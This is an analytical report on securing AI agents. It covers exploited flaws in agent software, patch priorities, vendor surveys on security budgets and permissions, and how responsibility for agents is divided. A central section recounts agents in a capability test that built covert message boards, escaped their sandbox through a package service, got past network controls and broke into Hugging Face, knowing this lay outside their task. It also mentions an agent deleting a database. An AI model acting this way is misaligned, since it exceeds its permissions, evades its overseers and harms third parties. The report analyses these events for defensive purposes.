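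- LiteLLM had a flaw added in June, as the news aggregator Particle.news reported, and another on 2 September. The September additions also covered Kestra, which automates workflows, and the web framework Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Langflow and LiteLLM therefore account for at least five entries in 2026. The catalogue does not record how many victims each flaw had or how much they lost, so it cannot show whether infrastructure or model behaviour causes more harm. It does show that attackers are exploiting these flaws now, which researchers' demonstrations cannot establish.

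The March additions also included Trivy, a security scanner into which somebody had inserted malicious code. Companies that installed the affected version could have introduced a weakness into their own systems.

LiteLLM's record also shows a conflict between two common pieces of advice, to delay updates and to install them promptly. Fixing exact versions and waiting before updating would have protected a company from the sabotaged versions, which were available for only three hours, but waiting too long would have left it with flaws that attackers were exploiting. A short delay for routine updates, with exceptions for flaws under attack, would reduce both risks, but somebody has to spend time deciding which updates are urgent.

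### Both layers fail: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must find a way to exploit a known software weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

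The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and the agents used this exception to get out.

The trouble began during training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began exchanging information. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

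On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff said the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff then found the break-in, removed the shared credentials, blocked the known routes and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The people leading this response did not know how important the message board was.

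After the repairs, a shared service could still reach the internet. On 8 July, agents built a new message board out of folder names in Artifactory and used the shared service to reach the internet again. The next day, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got round them by exploiting Artifactory.

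Agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The model layer failed just as badly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active there, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task.

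No attacker directed the agents. Many had impossible tasks, although nobody had intended this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

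OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a summary published with the technical report, traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned rewards for it. A few agents on the board refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

Better controls at either layer might have prevented or limited the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness used in the company's products. It also estimates that the company's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

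The company ran these tests itself, after learning what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. With that reduction, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of roughly 700, although they would have had far fewer collaborators.

The account of how the sandbox failed also relies mainly on information from OpenAI, because METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the compromise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

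The incident counts against the view that permissions are the main gap. Tighter access would have helped in some places, since many agents had shared one Artifactory credential. But METR found that the July message board required only the minimum permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could have used the board even under least privilege. OpenAI had to remove Artifactory from the research environment.

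The case for infrastructure work is simpler for Hugging Face. It had no say in how OpenAI trained or instructed its models, so it could protect itself only through its own systems. Any organisation attacked by somebody else's agent is in the same position, whether or not it uses agents itself.

### Testing the first step

Wang and colleagues tested how the coordination might have begun. Each main run had 70 agents based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, working in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note in their files, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake.

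When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it, the first about a minute after the run began. In a comparison run, the same line listed a read-only package mirror instead. None of the 70 agents in that run posted, including the 35 without a key, although the board was still running.

A written rule was much less effective. In another run, the prompt told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That prompt also contained a sentence about scoring, so the higher rate does not mean that the rule increased posting.

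The experiment does not reproduce the whole incident. OpenAI's agents had to turn a package service into a message board, whereas the agents in the experiment found one already listed for them. No agent in the experiment shared keys either, because none of those that held keys opened the board. Wang and colleagues did not try to reproduce the escape, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. They recommend keeping shared services out of sandboxes, an infrastructure measure that would prevent a model-behaviour problem.

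### More vulnerabilities need better selection

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws easier to find. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Clubic.

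At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of every 100,000 flaws. A company that chose patches at random would install about 70 for each one that fixed a flaw attackers were exploiting. This strongly favours choosing patches more carefully over trying to patch everything.

But because the total doubled while the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws doubled too. A company with typical software would have about twice as many to fix, even if it could identify exactly the flaws attackers exploit. The 1.4% is probably an underestimate, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

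CISA's catalogue is shorter but also growing. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions from 1 January to 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July, with 152 additions compared with 72 a year earlier. About 71% of the 2026 additions have identifiers from the same year, which suggests that companies often have little time to install a fix before attacks begin.

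A company could start by patching the flaws CISA lists, but waiting for a listing would sometimes mean patching too late. On 19 July, in a later stage of the OpenAI incident, agents discovered that the machine they were running on had a recently published Linux flaw. They found code that exploited it, adapted the code and took control of the machine. A sensible rule would therefore also prioritise flaws for which working attack code is public, especially on machines that run untrusted code.

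Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* identifies the flaws to fix first in each AI product it covers, based on evidence of exploitation and the estimated chance of attack in the next 30 days. Expel, which sells security monitoring, tracks 121 flaws in Langflow alone.

Companies cannot patch flaws that nobody knows about, and several of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in Artifactory were unknown at the time. Against such flaws, a company has to rely on isolation or on keeping the vulnerable service out of reach. For example, taking a Langflow server off the public internet would have protected it from outside attackers using any of the three flaws that CISA listed, and would also help against future flaws.

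CISA has responded to numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026, updated 1 December) says that these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the methods or the vulnerabilities involved. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences, starting with exposing fewer systems to the internet. Others include least privilege and prompt fixes for the most dangerous flaws.

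### Has attention to AI crowded out basic security?

Poizner, whose firm sells security tests, makes this argument most directly. Eykholt and colleagues, whose employer sells cloud and security services, say more cautiously that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes long known in older systems. Pirch and colleagues make a milder complaint, about the balance of research rather than company budgets. CISA, which has nothing to sell, gives mostly basic security advice but does not say that companies focus too much on AI.

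The evidence supports part of the argument. Both products that IBM tested lacked basic protections, attackers are exploiting ordinary flaws in agent software, and an overlooked package service gave OpenAI's agents a route to the internet. In each case, more infrastructure work would probably have been worthwhile.

Crowding out is a stronger claim, because it means that spending on the AI layer caused companies to neglect these protections. Showing that would require records of budgets or staff time from before and after a company began to worry about AI. Neither Poizner nor Eykholt and colleagues provide such records.

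IBM's tests suggest instead that developers neglected isolation because they believed the existing cloud systems already handled it. The bug-fixing assistant's defences against hostile text were also weak. They consisted largely of a list of permitted commands and the owner's approval, which the team regarded as consent "to any and all actions performed by the agent". If work on the AI layer had crowded out work on the container, these defences should have been stronger.

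The OpenAI incident does not fit the argument well either. OpenAI had invested in safeguards for its products and in monitoring agents' reasoning, but it applied neither to the tests in which the attack began. It also missed warnings from its conventional security tools. More attention to AI behaviour in May, when an internal team first saw the message board, might have prevented the incident.

Hardening infrastructure would also prevent only some of the harm. Containment breaches account for 10 of the 72 incidents with realised harm in ROGUE-AI, although the true share for infrastructure is probably higher. A stronger container would not have prevented deletions like the one at SaaStr.

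## Where do security money and controls go?

None of the main forecasts and surveys shows how organisations divide money or staff time among infrastructure, permissions and model behaviour. The forecasts cover company spending on security products, and the surveys cover which controls companies report having. Together they suggest that most companies protect agents mainly with tools they already own, and many give agents more access than the agents need. The survey percentages are less reliable than this general pattern, because security vendors paid for most of the surveys and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

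### What the spending forecasts count

The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to grow 68.7%, from about $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 1.2% of the roughly $240 billion that Gartner (2025) originally forecast for all information security that year. It is 1.1% of Gartner's September 2026 forecast of $247.5 billion, as reported in Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $9.76T IT spending forecast*.

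The total covers every laptop, mail server and office network, most of which have nothing to do with agents, so these figures don't show a split of 1% for the model layer and 99% for infrastructure. Much of what does protect agents is counted under other headings. For example, a company that runs an agent in a container on its existing cloud account pays for that protection through general cloud security. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026) puts 2025 spending on one such category, cloud workload protection, at $5.9 billion. That is twice the 2026 figure for securing AI, and nobody knows how much of it protects agents.

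Market figures for AI security also mix the layers. For 2026, Gartner puts AI application security at $508 million, control of how staff use AI at $433 million, governance platforms at $275 million and AI gateways at $251 million. It labels the remaining $1,368 million, nearly half the total, "other". Even the named categories are hard to assign to one layer. For example, a gateway can restrict which tools an agent may call and also filter hostile text, so its price covers both permissions and model behaviour.

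Gartner's total covers the network security, software and services that companies buy, but not the time of their own staff. This omission matters most for permission controls, because an engineer can narrow a database account's rights in an afternoon without buying anything.

Growth rates also depend on how spending is classified. Gartner first included securing AI in its security forecast in June 2026, under "other security software". That category's expected annual growth rose from 5.1% to 18.5%.

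### What companies report about their budgets

Arkose Labs (2026), which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI. In the results, published in March, they reported that an average of about 6% of their security budgets went to "AI-agent risk". One in ten did not track it separately.

The 6% is about five times the share in Gartner's forecasts, but both figures could be right. Respondents may have included staff time and general tools. "AI-agent risk" can also include attacks by other people's agents, and defending against those is a large part of Arkose's business. The published result does not divide the 6% by layer.

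McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that products built to manage agents will take about 15% of corporate security budgets by 2029, more than triple their share in 2026. The largest amounts would go to identity and access, governance, and data protection, with less for cloud and network security. The projection comes from an article about business opportunities for security providers.

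McKinsey also expects total security budgets to grow by only about 2.5% a year, so spending on AI could crowd out other work. At that rate, a budget of $100 million would grow to about $108 million in three years. Spending on agents would rise from less than $5 million to about $16 million, so spending on everything else would have to fall from more than $95 million to about $92 million. But if the budget grew by 10.8% a year, the rate Gartner expects for the whole security market until 2030, it would reach $136 million in three years and spending on everything else would rise too.

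Security chiefs mostly expect AI to bring extra money. In March 2026, the consultancy BCG and the research network GLG asked 302 chief information security officers (CISOs) how they expected AI adoption to affect their overall cybersecurity spending over three to five years. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports that 49% expected spending to rise for a year or two and then return to normal growth, while only 18% thought AI would mainly move money between categories. These are expectations about total budgets, so some security spending could still be crowded out at particular companies.

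Of the same CISOs, 69% expected to spend more on cloud and container security in 2026, the highest share for any kind of security product. Identity and access management came ninth, with 46%. These figures are weak evidence that infrastructure gets too much of the security effort, because they cover the security of the whole company and show how many companies plan an increase, not how large it is. BCG's list of products also has no separate entry for the behaviour of AI agents, so respondents had no direct way to report spending on it.

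VentureBeat, a technology news site, came closest to asking how companies divide security money among types of control. Between January and March 2026, it surveyed companies with more than 100 employees and reported that monitoring took 24% of security budgets in February and 45% in March. It attributed the low February figure to companies moving money into sandboxes and into tools that block forbidden actions.

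Only 50 people answered in February and 20 in March, so the change could easily be chance. VentureBeat's percentages also exactly match 12 of the 50 and 9 of the 20 choosing monitoring from a list, so they may be shares of respondents rather than of budgets. Monitoring also doesn't belong to a single layer, since it can mean watching network traffic or watching what an agent decides to do.

### Which parts of an agent have their own controls?

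Security practitioners Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu provide a better picture of controls. In July 2026 they published an open invitation to a five-minute survey on how organisations secure AI, and more than 300 security professionals completed it. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, then controls developed in-house. They used products made specifically for AI security least often, which helps explain why Gartner's figure is so small.

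The survey also covered which AI assets had dedicated controls, meaning controls set up for that asset in particular. Three were the least likely to have them:

- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data and is much the same as the harness
- runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved content and memory that the agent works from
- agent identity, meaning the credentials it acts with.

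Zeltser and Yu's respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their greatest worry. Prompt injection arrives through runtime data, and permission controls apply to an agent's identity. Zeltser suggests that companies extended their existing tools to the AI assets that most resembled what they already protected, such as code and infrastructure. If so, infrastructure was covered earlier because the tools already existed, regardless of how anyone ranked the dangers.

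The vendor HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern among more than 500 security professionals. Encryption and secure deployment were becoming common, but companies were less consistent about monitoring AI systems as they ran or testing them with attacks.

An asset without a dedicated control may still be protected; for example, a company's ordinary identity system might manage agents' accounts well. Respondents also chose to take part, so they probably think about AI security more than most people do. Zeltser and Yu ran the survey partly to test their AI Defense Matrix, a planning grid whose rows are kinds of AI asset. According to Zeltser, an asset gets a row only if it needs defences beyond traditional security. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well companies protect ordinary servers and networks.

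Almost no respondents named AI-generated code as their main concern, although it was the asset they most often reported having and fewer than half of the organisations with it had a dedicated control for it. Respondents may trust their existing tools for checking code, or they may not have thought about the risk.

BCG asked 70 of its respondents a more detailed question about which capabilities their organisation was "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities". Of these, 41% said their organisation used formal AI governance and 31% said it regularly replaced passwords and keys. Smaller shares reported monitoring and logging of agents (23%), limits on agents' actions (17%), prompt injection detection (16%), and governance of accounts used by software (13%). Permission controls appear near both the top and the bottom of this list, so it does not show that companies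 favour one layer. With 70 respondents, the gap between 17% and 13% is about three people.

### Broad permissions and missing records

Several surveys asked about permissions. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, conducted the most detailed one for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to Cequence's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents.

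*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted, while the rest relied on permissions granted earlier, periodic reviews or access inherited from someone else. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped, and many of the abandoned agents still had working credentials.

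By contrast, 65% of companies in a VentureBeat survey enforced agents' permissions, according to *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*. This is compatible with the previous result, since a company can strictly enforce a permission that is far too broad. But only 18% isolated their high-risk agents and 8% did both, which implies that about a quarter did neither. Isolation is an infrastructure control, so its rarity weakens the argument that companies already do too much infrastructure work on agents.

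*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comments from an executive at Illumio, which sells tools for containing breaches. Most respondents considered restricting AI's access more important than anticipating every possible attack. But when asked to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular option. Guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI), outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top.

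Because each respondent could name only two controls, the one ranked last may still be widely used. The result does show that many companies rely on the model to follow its instructions, which casts doubt on the idea that they ignore the model layer. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara thinks companies rely less on permissions because it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt a useful tool. He says they therefore plan to tighten access later but rarely do.

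In a Cloud Security Alliance survey covered by The Paypers, companies that had had an incident were more likely to then prioritise risk management (29%) or monitoring (28%) than permission control (19%). When an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically, while 38% required a person's approval and 24% required a log entry.

Many companies also keep poor records of what their agents do. EMA found that just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of a given agent's actions over the past 30 days. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% claimed to know how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Although the questions differed, both results suggest that roughly half of companies would struggle to reconstruct an incident or establish whether planted text, excessive access or a bad decision caused it.

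Some security professionals plan to spend more on monitoring agents. In a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells tools that look for unusual behaviour, 43% of security professionals named AI agents as the area where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was more than three times the share for the next most common answer. However, the question only compared uses of behavioural monitoring, so it can't show that respondents preferred monitoring to better containers or narrower permissions.

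About 72% of Abnormal's respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers. While 76% kept a record of normal behaviour for people's sign-ins, only about half did so for agents, and nearly half rated their organisation as not at all effective at defining what is normal for an agent.

### How many companies have had a problem?

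In surveys that ask whether agents have caused trouble, the share answering yes ranges from 21% to 95%, mostly because the surveys counted different things. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from the security company Trellix. DIGIT covered a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. The table also includes a Cloud Security Alliance survey, which was sponsored by the agent-security company Zenity, according to Claw Times.

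| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix, October 2026 | 600 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 employees | An agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident in the past year | 95% |
| Gravitee, 2026 | 750 technology chiefs in the UK and US | "Experienced or suspected" a security or privacy breach by an agent | 88% |
| Survey covered by Zorz, October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
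| EMA for Cequence, 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access" | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 respondents | Agents exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| IBM, July 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% |

EMA's 65% includes near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents had measurable harm and 36% had a near miss that they caught in time. The question also combines exceeding intended scope with using unauthorised access, although an agent can exceed its scope using only authorised access. However, 47% of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable list of their agents, so some who reported no problem may have had one without knowing.

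Trellix's figure is even less informative. Of the 600 companies, 587 had an insider incident, and 78% counted AI agents as insiders. With so many incidents and such a broad definition, at least one was almost certain to involve an agent. At the 587 companies, AI systems accounted for an average of 28% of insider incidents, careless staff for 43% and deliberate abuse by staff for 29%. Those averages give a better idea of scale, but do not measure how serious the incidents were.

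The wording of a result also changes as others repeat it. Gravitee's 88% includes both companies that had an incident and companies that only suspected one. VentureBeat, citing Gravitee, wrote that 88% had reported incidents and gave the sample as 919 people.

### The breach-cost study

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report has an advantage over the other surveys because it studies organisations that have suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute carried out the 2026 study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. It covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

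More than 20% of surveyed organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) lists the most common causes as compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations that affected AI workloads (27%). These are mainly infrastructure problems. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) quotes the IBM report's conclusion that such incidents indicate "governance failures — not model risk".

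IBM's own numbers support a weaker conclusion. The two leading causes account for at most 54% of the AI breaches (if no breach involved both), so at least 46% had some other cause. Attacks on the model also cost slightly more, according to Kiteworks, which sells tools for controlling access to data. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, and attacks that extract private data by probing a model's outputs cost $6.07 million, compared with $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations. The most common cause therefore does not necessarily deserve the most money.

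The study's best-known finding, reported in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. On its own, this is weak evidence that missing controls lead to breaches, because only 40% of all the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data.

If 21% of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and both access figures measure the same thing, then about 32% of the organisations without access controls had such a breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. This large difference supports spending on permissions.

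This is still a rough calculation. "Lacked proper controls" is a stricter test than "used any controls", and people tend to judge their controls more harshly after a breach. Companies that control access to AI may also be more careful in general, in which case the controls would explain only part of the apparent benefit. All 602 organisations had suffered a breach of some kind, so the study cannot compare them with companies that avoided one.

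The study also concerns breaches, in which somebody gains access to data they should not have. An agent that deletes its owner's database, as one did at SaaStr, exposes no data and would probably not count. The study therefore misses much of the harm that involves no attacker. Some of the AI systems it covers are also not agents.

### How far can the surveys be trusted?

Some articles about IBM's findings misreport its figures. Security Management gave the average cost of a breach as $6 million, but IBM's figure for all breaches is $4.99 million. The $6 million applies only to breaches in which attackers used AI. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, wrote that attackers got in through a compromised interface, connected application or misconfigured cloud service at about one in five affected companies, but IBM gives 27% for each of two causes.

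Survey answers also depend on who responds. In a survey by the security training organisation SANS (2026), half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagreed. Trellix and BCG surveyed only CISOs, and EMA surveyed only leaders. These respondents may know the policy better than the settings on a particular agent. Satisfaction ratings are also hard to interpret. In VentureBeat's June 2026 survey of 107 companies, respondents were satisfied with their agent-security controls, yet a clear majority planned to change their tools within a year.

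BCG's evidence for the benefit of controls also has weaknesses. Companies with at least seven AI security controls reported serious harm from AI threats less often than those with three or fewer, but the comparison rests on 18 respondents in one group and 26 in the other. A company that can afford seven controls probably has other advantages too.

Three findings recur. First, companies rely mostly on general tools or on whatever their providers supply. Zeltser and Yu found this, as did VentureBeat, where 92% defaulted to security from cloud and AI providers. Second, about half of companies cannot fully trace what their agents did. Third, surveys by EMA, IBM and the Cloud Security Alliance found that permissions are often too broad or go unchecked.

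Most of these sponsors stand to gain from the last finding. Cequence and Zenity sell controls for agents, and IBM sells identity and cloud security. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers with nothing to sell, since a company is unlikely to pay for a survey that concludes its customers need nothing new. The finding has some independent support from Wang and colleagues' catalogue, where unchecked authority was the second most common cause of realised harm.

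The surveys therefore support the permissions view more than the other two views, but they do not show that companies should move money out of infrastructure. Zeltser and Yu's respondents had few controls designed for the text their agents read, and few of the companies VentureBeat surveyed isolated their riskiest agents.

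## Who is responsible for what an agent decides to do?

Several groups usually share the work of securing an agent, and often none of them is clearly responsible for a harmful choice that the agent makes with valid access. Commonly, a central security team looks after hosts, networks and identity, while product or machine-learning teams write the prompts, connect the tools and evaluate the results. The model's developer, usually another company, handles training. Surveys and interviews suggest that these gaps in responsibility exist, but don't establish that they lead companies to spend on the wrong controls.

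IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, illustrates a similar division of responsibility within a company. In it, senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach. Product teams design, test and monitor each agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and probe agents for weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems.

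Decisions about access involve several of these groups. IMDA gives an example from the consultancy PwC Singapore, where agents draft research sections for internal reports. A technology risk team advises on access rights, a development team configures the tools, and a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use. This works partly because a person reviews every draft before anyone relies on it. An agent that acts without such a review needs exact limits on its access, which somebody has to set.

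### How a bad decision falls between teams

Suppose a retailer builds an agent that answers customers' complaints and issues refunds.

1. The security team gives the agent an account on the payment system, checks that a manager approved it and stores the key safely. The account has the same rights as a human support worker's, which allow any number of refunds up to $100 each.
2. The product team writes a prompt telling the agent to refund only genuine complaints. It tests the agent on past conversations, none of which includes a faulty order history.
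3. The model's developer has trained the model to follow instructions and resist hostile text, but knows nothing about this retailer's refunds.
4. A software fault lists one customer's order 50 times. The agent refunds $90 for each entry, $4,500 in total. The payment system accepts every request because the account is valid and each refund is under the limit.
5. The security team finds no intrusion and closes its investigation. The product team concludes that the model misread the data. The developer points to its advice that a person should approve important actions.

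All three groups did their assigned jobs. A daily cap on refunds to any one customer would have prevented most of the loss. The product team knew what normal refunds looked like and the security team controlled the account, but nobody was assigned to combine that knowledge and control to set a cap.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes parties similarly blaming one another after a prompt injection attack exposes customers' personal data. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. CoSAI proposes naming exactly one accountable party for each component.

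Even then, two parties share responsibility for access. In CoSAI's example, the deploying organisation defines which data the chatbot may reach, and the application developer builds the controls that enforce this. When one company does both jobs, as the retailer does, two of its own teams divide the responsibility.

### Developers, tool providers and deployers

The Frontier Model Forum also treats agent security as a shared responsibility, but it divides the work differently from CoSAI.

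| Party | Frontier Model Forum | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate likely uses; improve defences against injected instructions, corrupted memory and unsafe tool use | Train and test the model securely; document known weaknesses |
| Tool or harness provider | Defined as a group, with no duties of its own in the list | Provide sandboxing; take the main responsibility for safety controls on tool use |
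| Deployer | Provide sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs where appropriate | Classify data; define what the agent may reach; handle incidents |
| User | Choose what to use the agent for and how much access to grant | Follow usage policies; report problems |

The most important difference is that the Forum makes deployers responsible for the sandbox, while CoSAI assigns it to the companies that supply agent platforms and frameworks. Either arrangement could work, but if a deployer and its supplier each expect the other to provide isolation, neither will switch the sandbox on.

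The Forum's brief also lists no specific responsibilities for harness providers, even though it calls the harness a natural place to monitor and block an agent's actions. CoSAI fills this gap by giving platform and framework providers the main responsibility for controls on tool use, and application developers a supporting role.

Older responsibility schemes need changing too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), the Alliance's earlier matrix divided 247 control objectives among five roles in the AI supply chain. The Alliance designed that matrix for AI services in general, before it had to account for agents that delegate work to other agents and use other organisations' tools.

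IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises them to settle security duties in their contracts and to ask suppliers for features such as narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, IMDA suggests building an alternative or keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

CoSAI describes a case in which a Canadian court made an airline pay $812.02 because its chatbot gave a customer the wrong policy on bereavement fares. The airline could not pass the blame to its software. But the case concerned a chatbot's statement, so it doesn't settle who would pay for an agent's unauthorised action.

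Leaving responsibility with users is the least promising option. Eykholt and colleagues, who ran IBM's penetration tests, say that developers often leave security to vague prompts or to users who cannot fully judge the risks. Professional reviewers may not be much more reliable. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security operations staff, one practitioner expected colleagues to start trusting a language model and eventually skip their reviews because that was easier. Requiring a signature makes someone formally responsible but doesn't ensure that they check anything.

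### How AI laboratories divide the work

Outsiders can see only part of how AI laboratories organise security, product safeguards and alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend). OpenAI runs separate reward programmes for reports of safety problems and reports of security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety programme covers problems including prompt injection by third parties and harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, even when they do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability.

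Two teams assess the reports and may pass them to each other depending on "scope and ownership". An outsider can therefore report an agent that misuses valid access, even if no security flaw is involved. The programme rules don't specify which team must then fix the problem, or how the staff who train the models take part.

The Hugging Face incident shows how poor communication between teams can weaken a security response. If the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May had explained its importance to the staff leading the response in July, those staff might have looked for a replacement board after closing the first one.

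How people explain an incident also determines who has to act. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent testing failures at leading laboratories came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards from years earlier would have prevented. If that is right, infrastructure staff have to fix the problem. OpenAI traced some of its agents' behaviour to training, which means the people who train models have to act too. A laboratory that accepted only one explanation for such an incident could leave nobody responsible for fixing the other cause.

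### How often is ownership unsettled?

Zeltser and Yu also asked survey respondents who was accountable for decisions about securing AI. The most common answer was the CISO or central security leadership, but fewer than half gave it. One in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and the same proportion said their organisation had not yet settled the question.

According to Zeltser, respondents in the unsettled group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The unsettled group was one in eight of roughly 300 people, or about 40, so a few answers could change this result substantially. For example, if 10% of the CISO group had no dedicated control, the same rate in the unsettled group would be about four people, and double the rate would be about eight.

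Conflict over ownership seems to be more common than having no owner at all. HiddenLayer (2026) reported in a press release that 73% of organisations had internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. The release doesn't define conflict, which could mean anything from a brief disagreement to a dispute that stopped a project. It gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but HiddenLayer's page for the same report refers to research from more than 500 security professionals. The question covered AI in general, not only agents.

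Survey results differ on which executive is in charge of AI security. In an Acuvity AI survey reported by Security Magazine, chief information officers (CIOs) led it at 29% of companies, while CISOs ranked fourth at 14.5%. Zeltser and Yu surveyed security professionals, who may be more likely to work where a CISO has a strong role. The two surveys may also have defined responsibility differently, since one executive can lead the daily work while another is accountable for decisions.

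The person who decides to buy an AI tool may not be the one held accountable when it causes an incident. In a survey by Aikido (2026), 53% of respondents said their organisation would hold the security team accountable for an incident caused by AI-written code, though they could choose more than one answer. *The State of AI Governance 2026*, by the audit firm Schellman (2026), found that 42% of organisations leave decisions about buying AI to the CIO or head of IT. The two figures come from different samples and questions, so they can't show how often the two roles conflict within one company.

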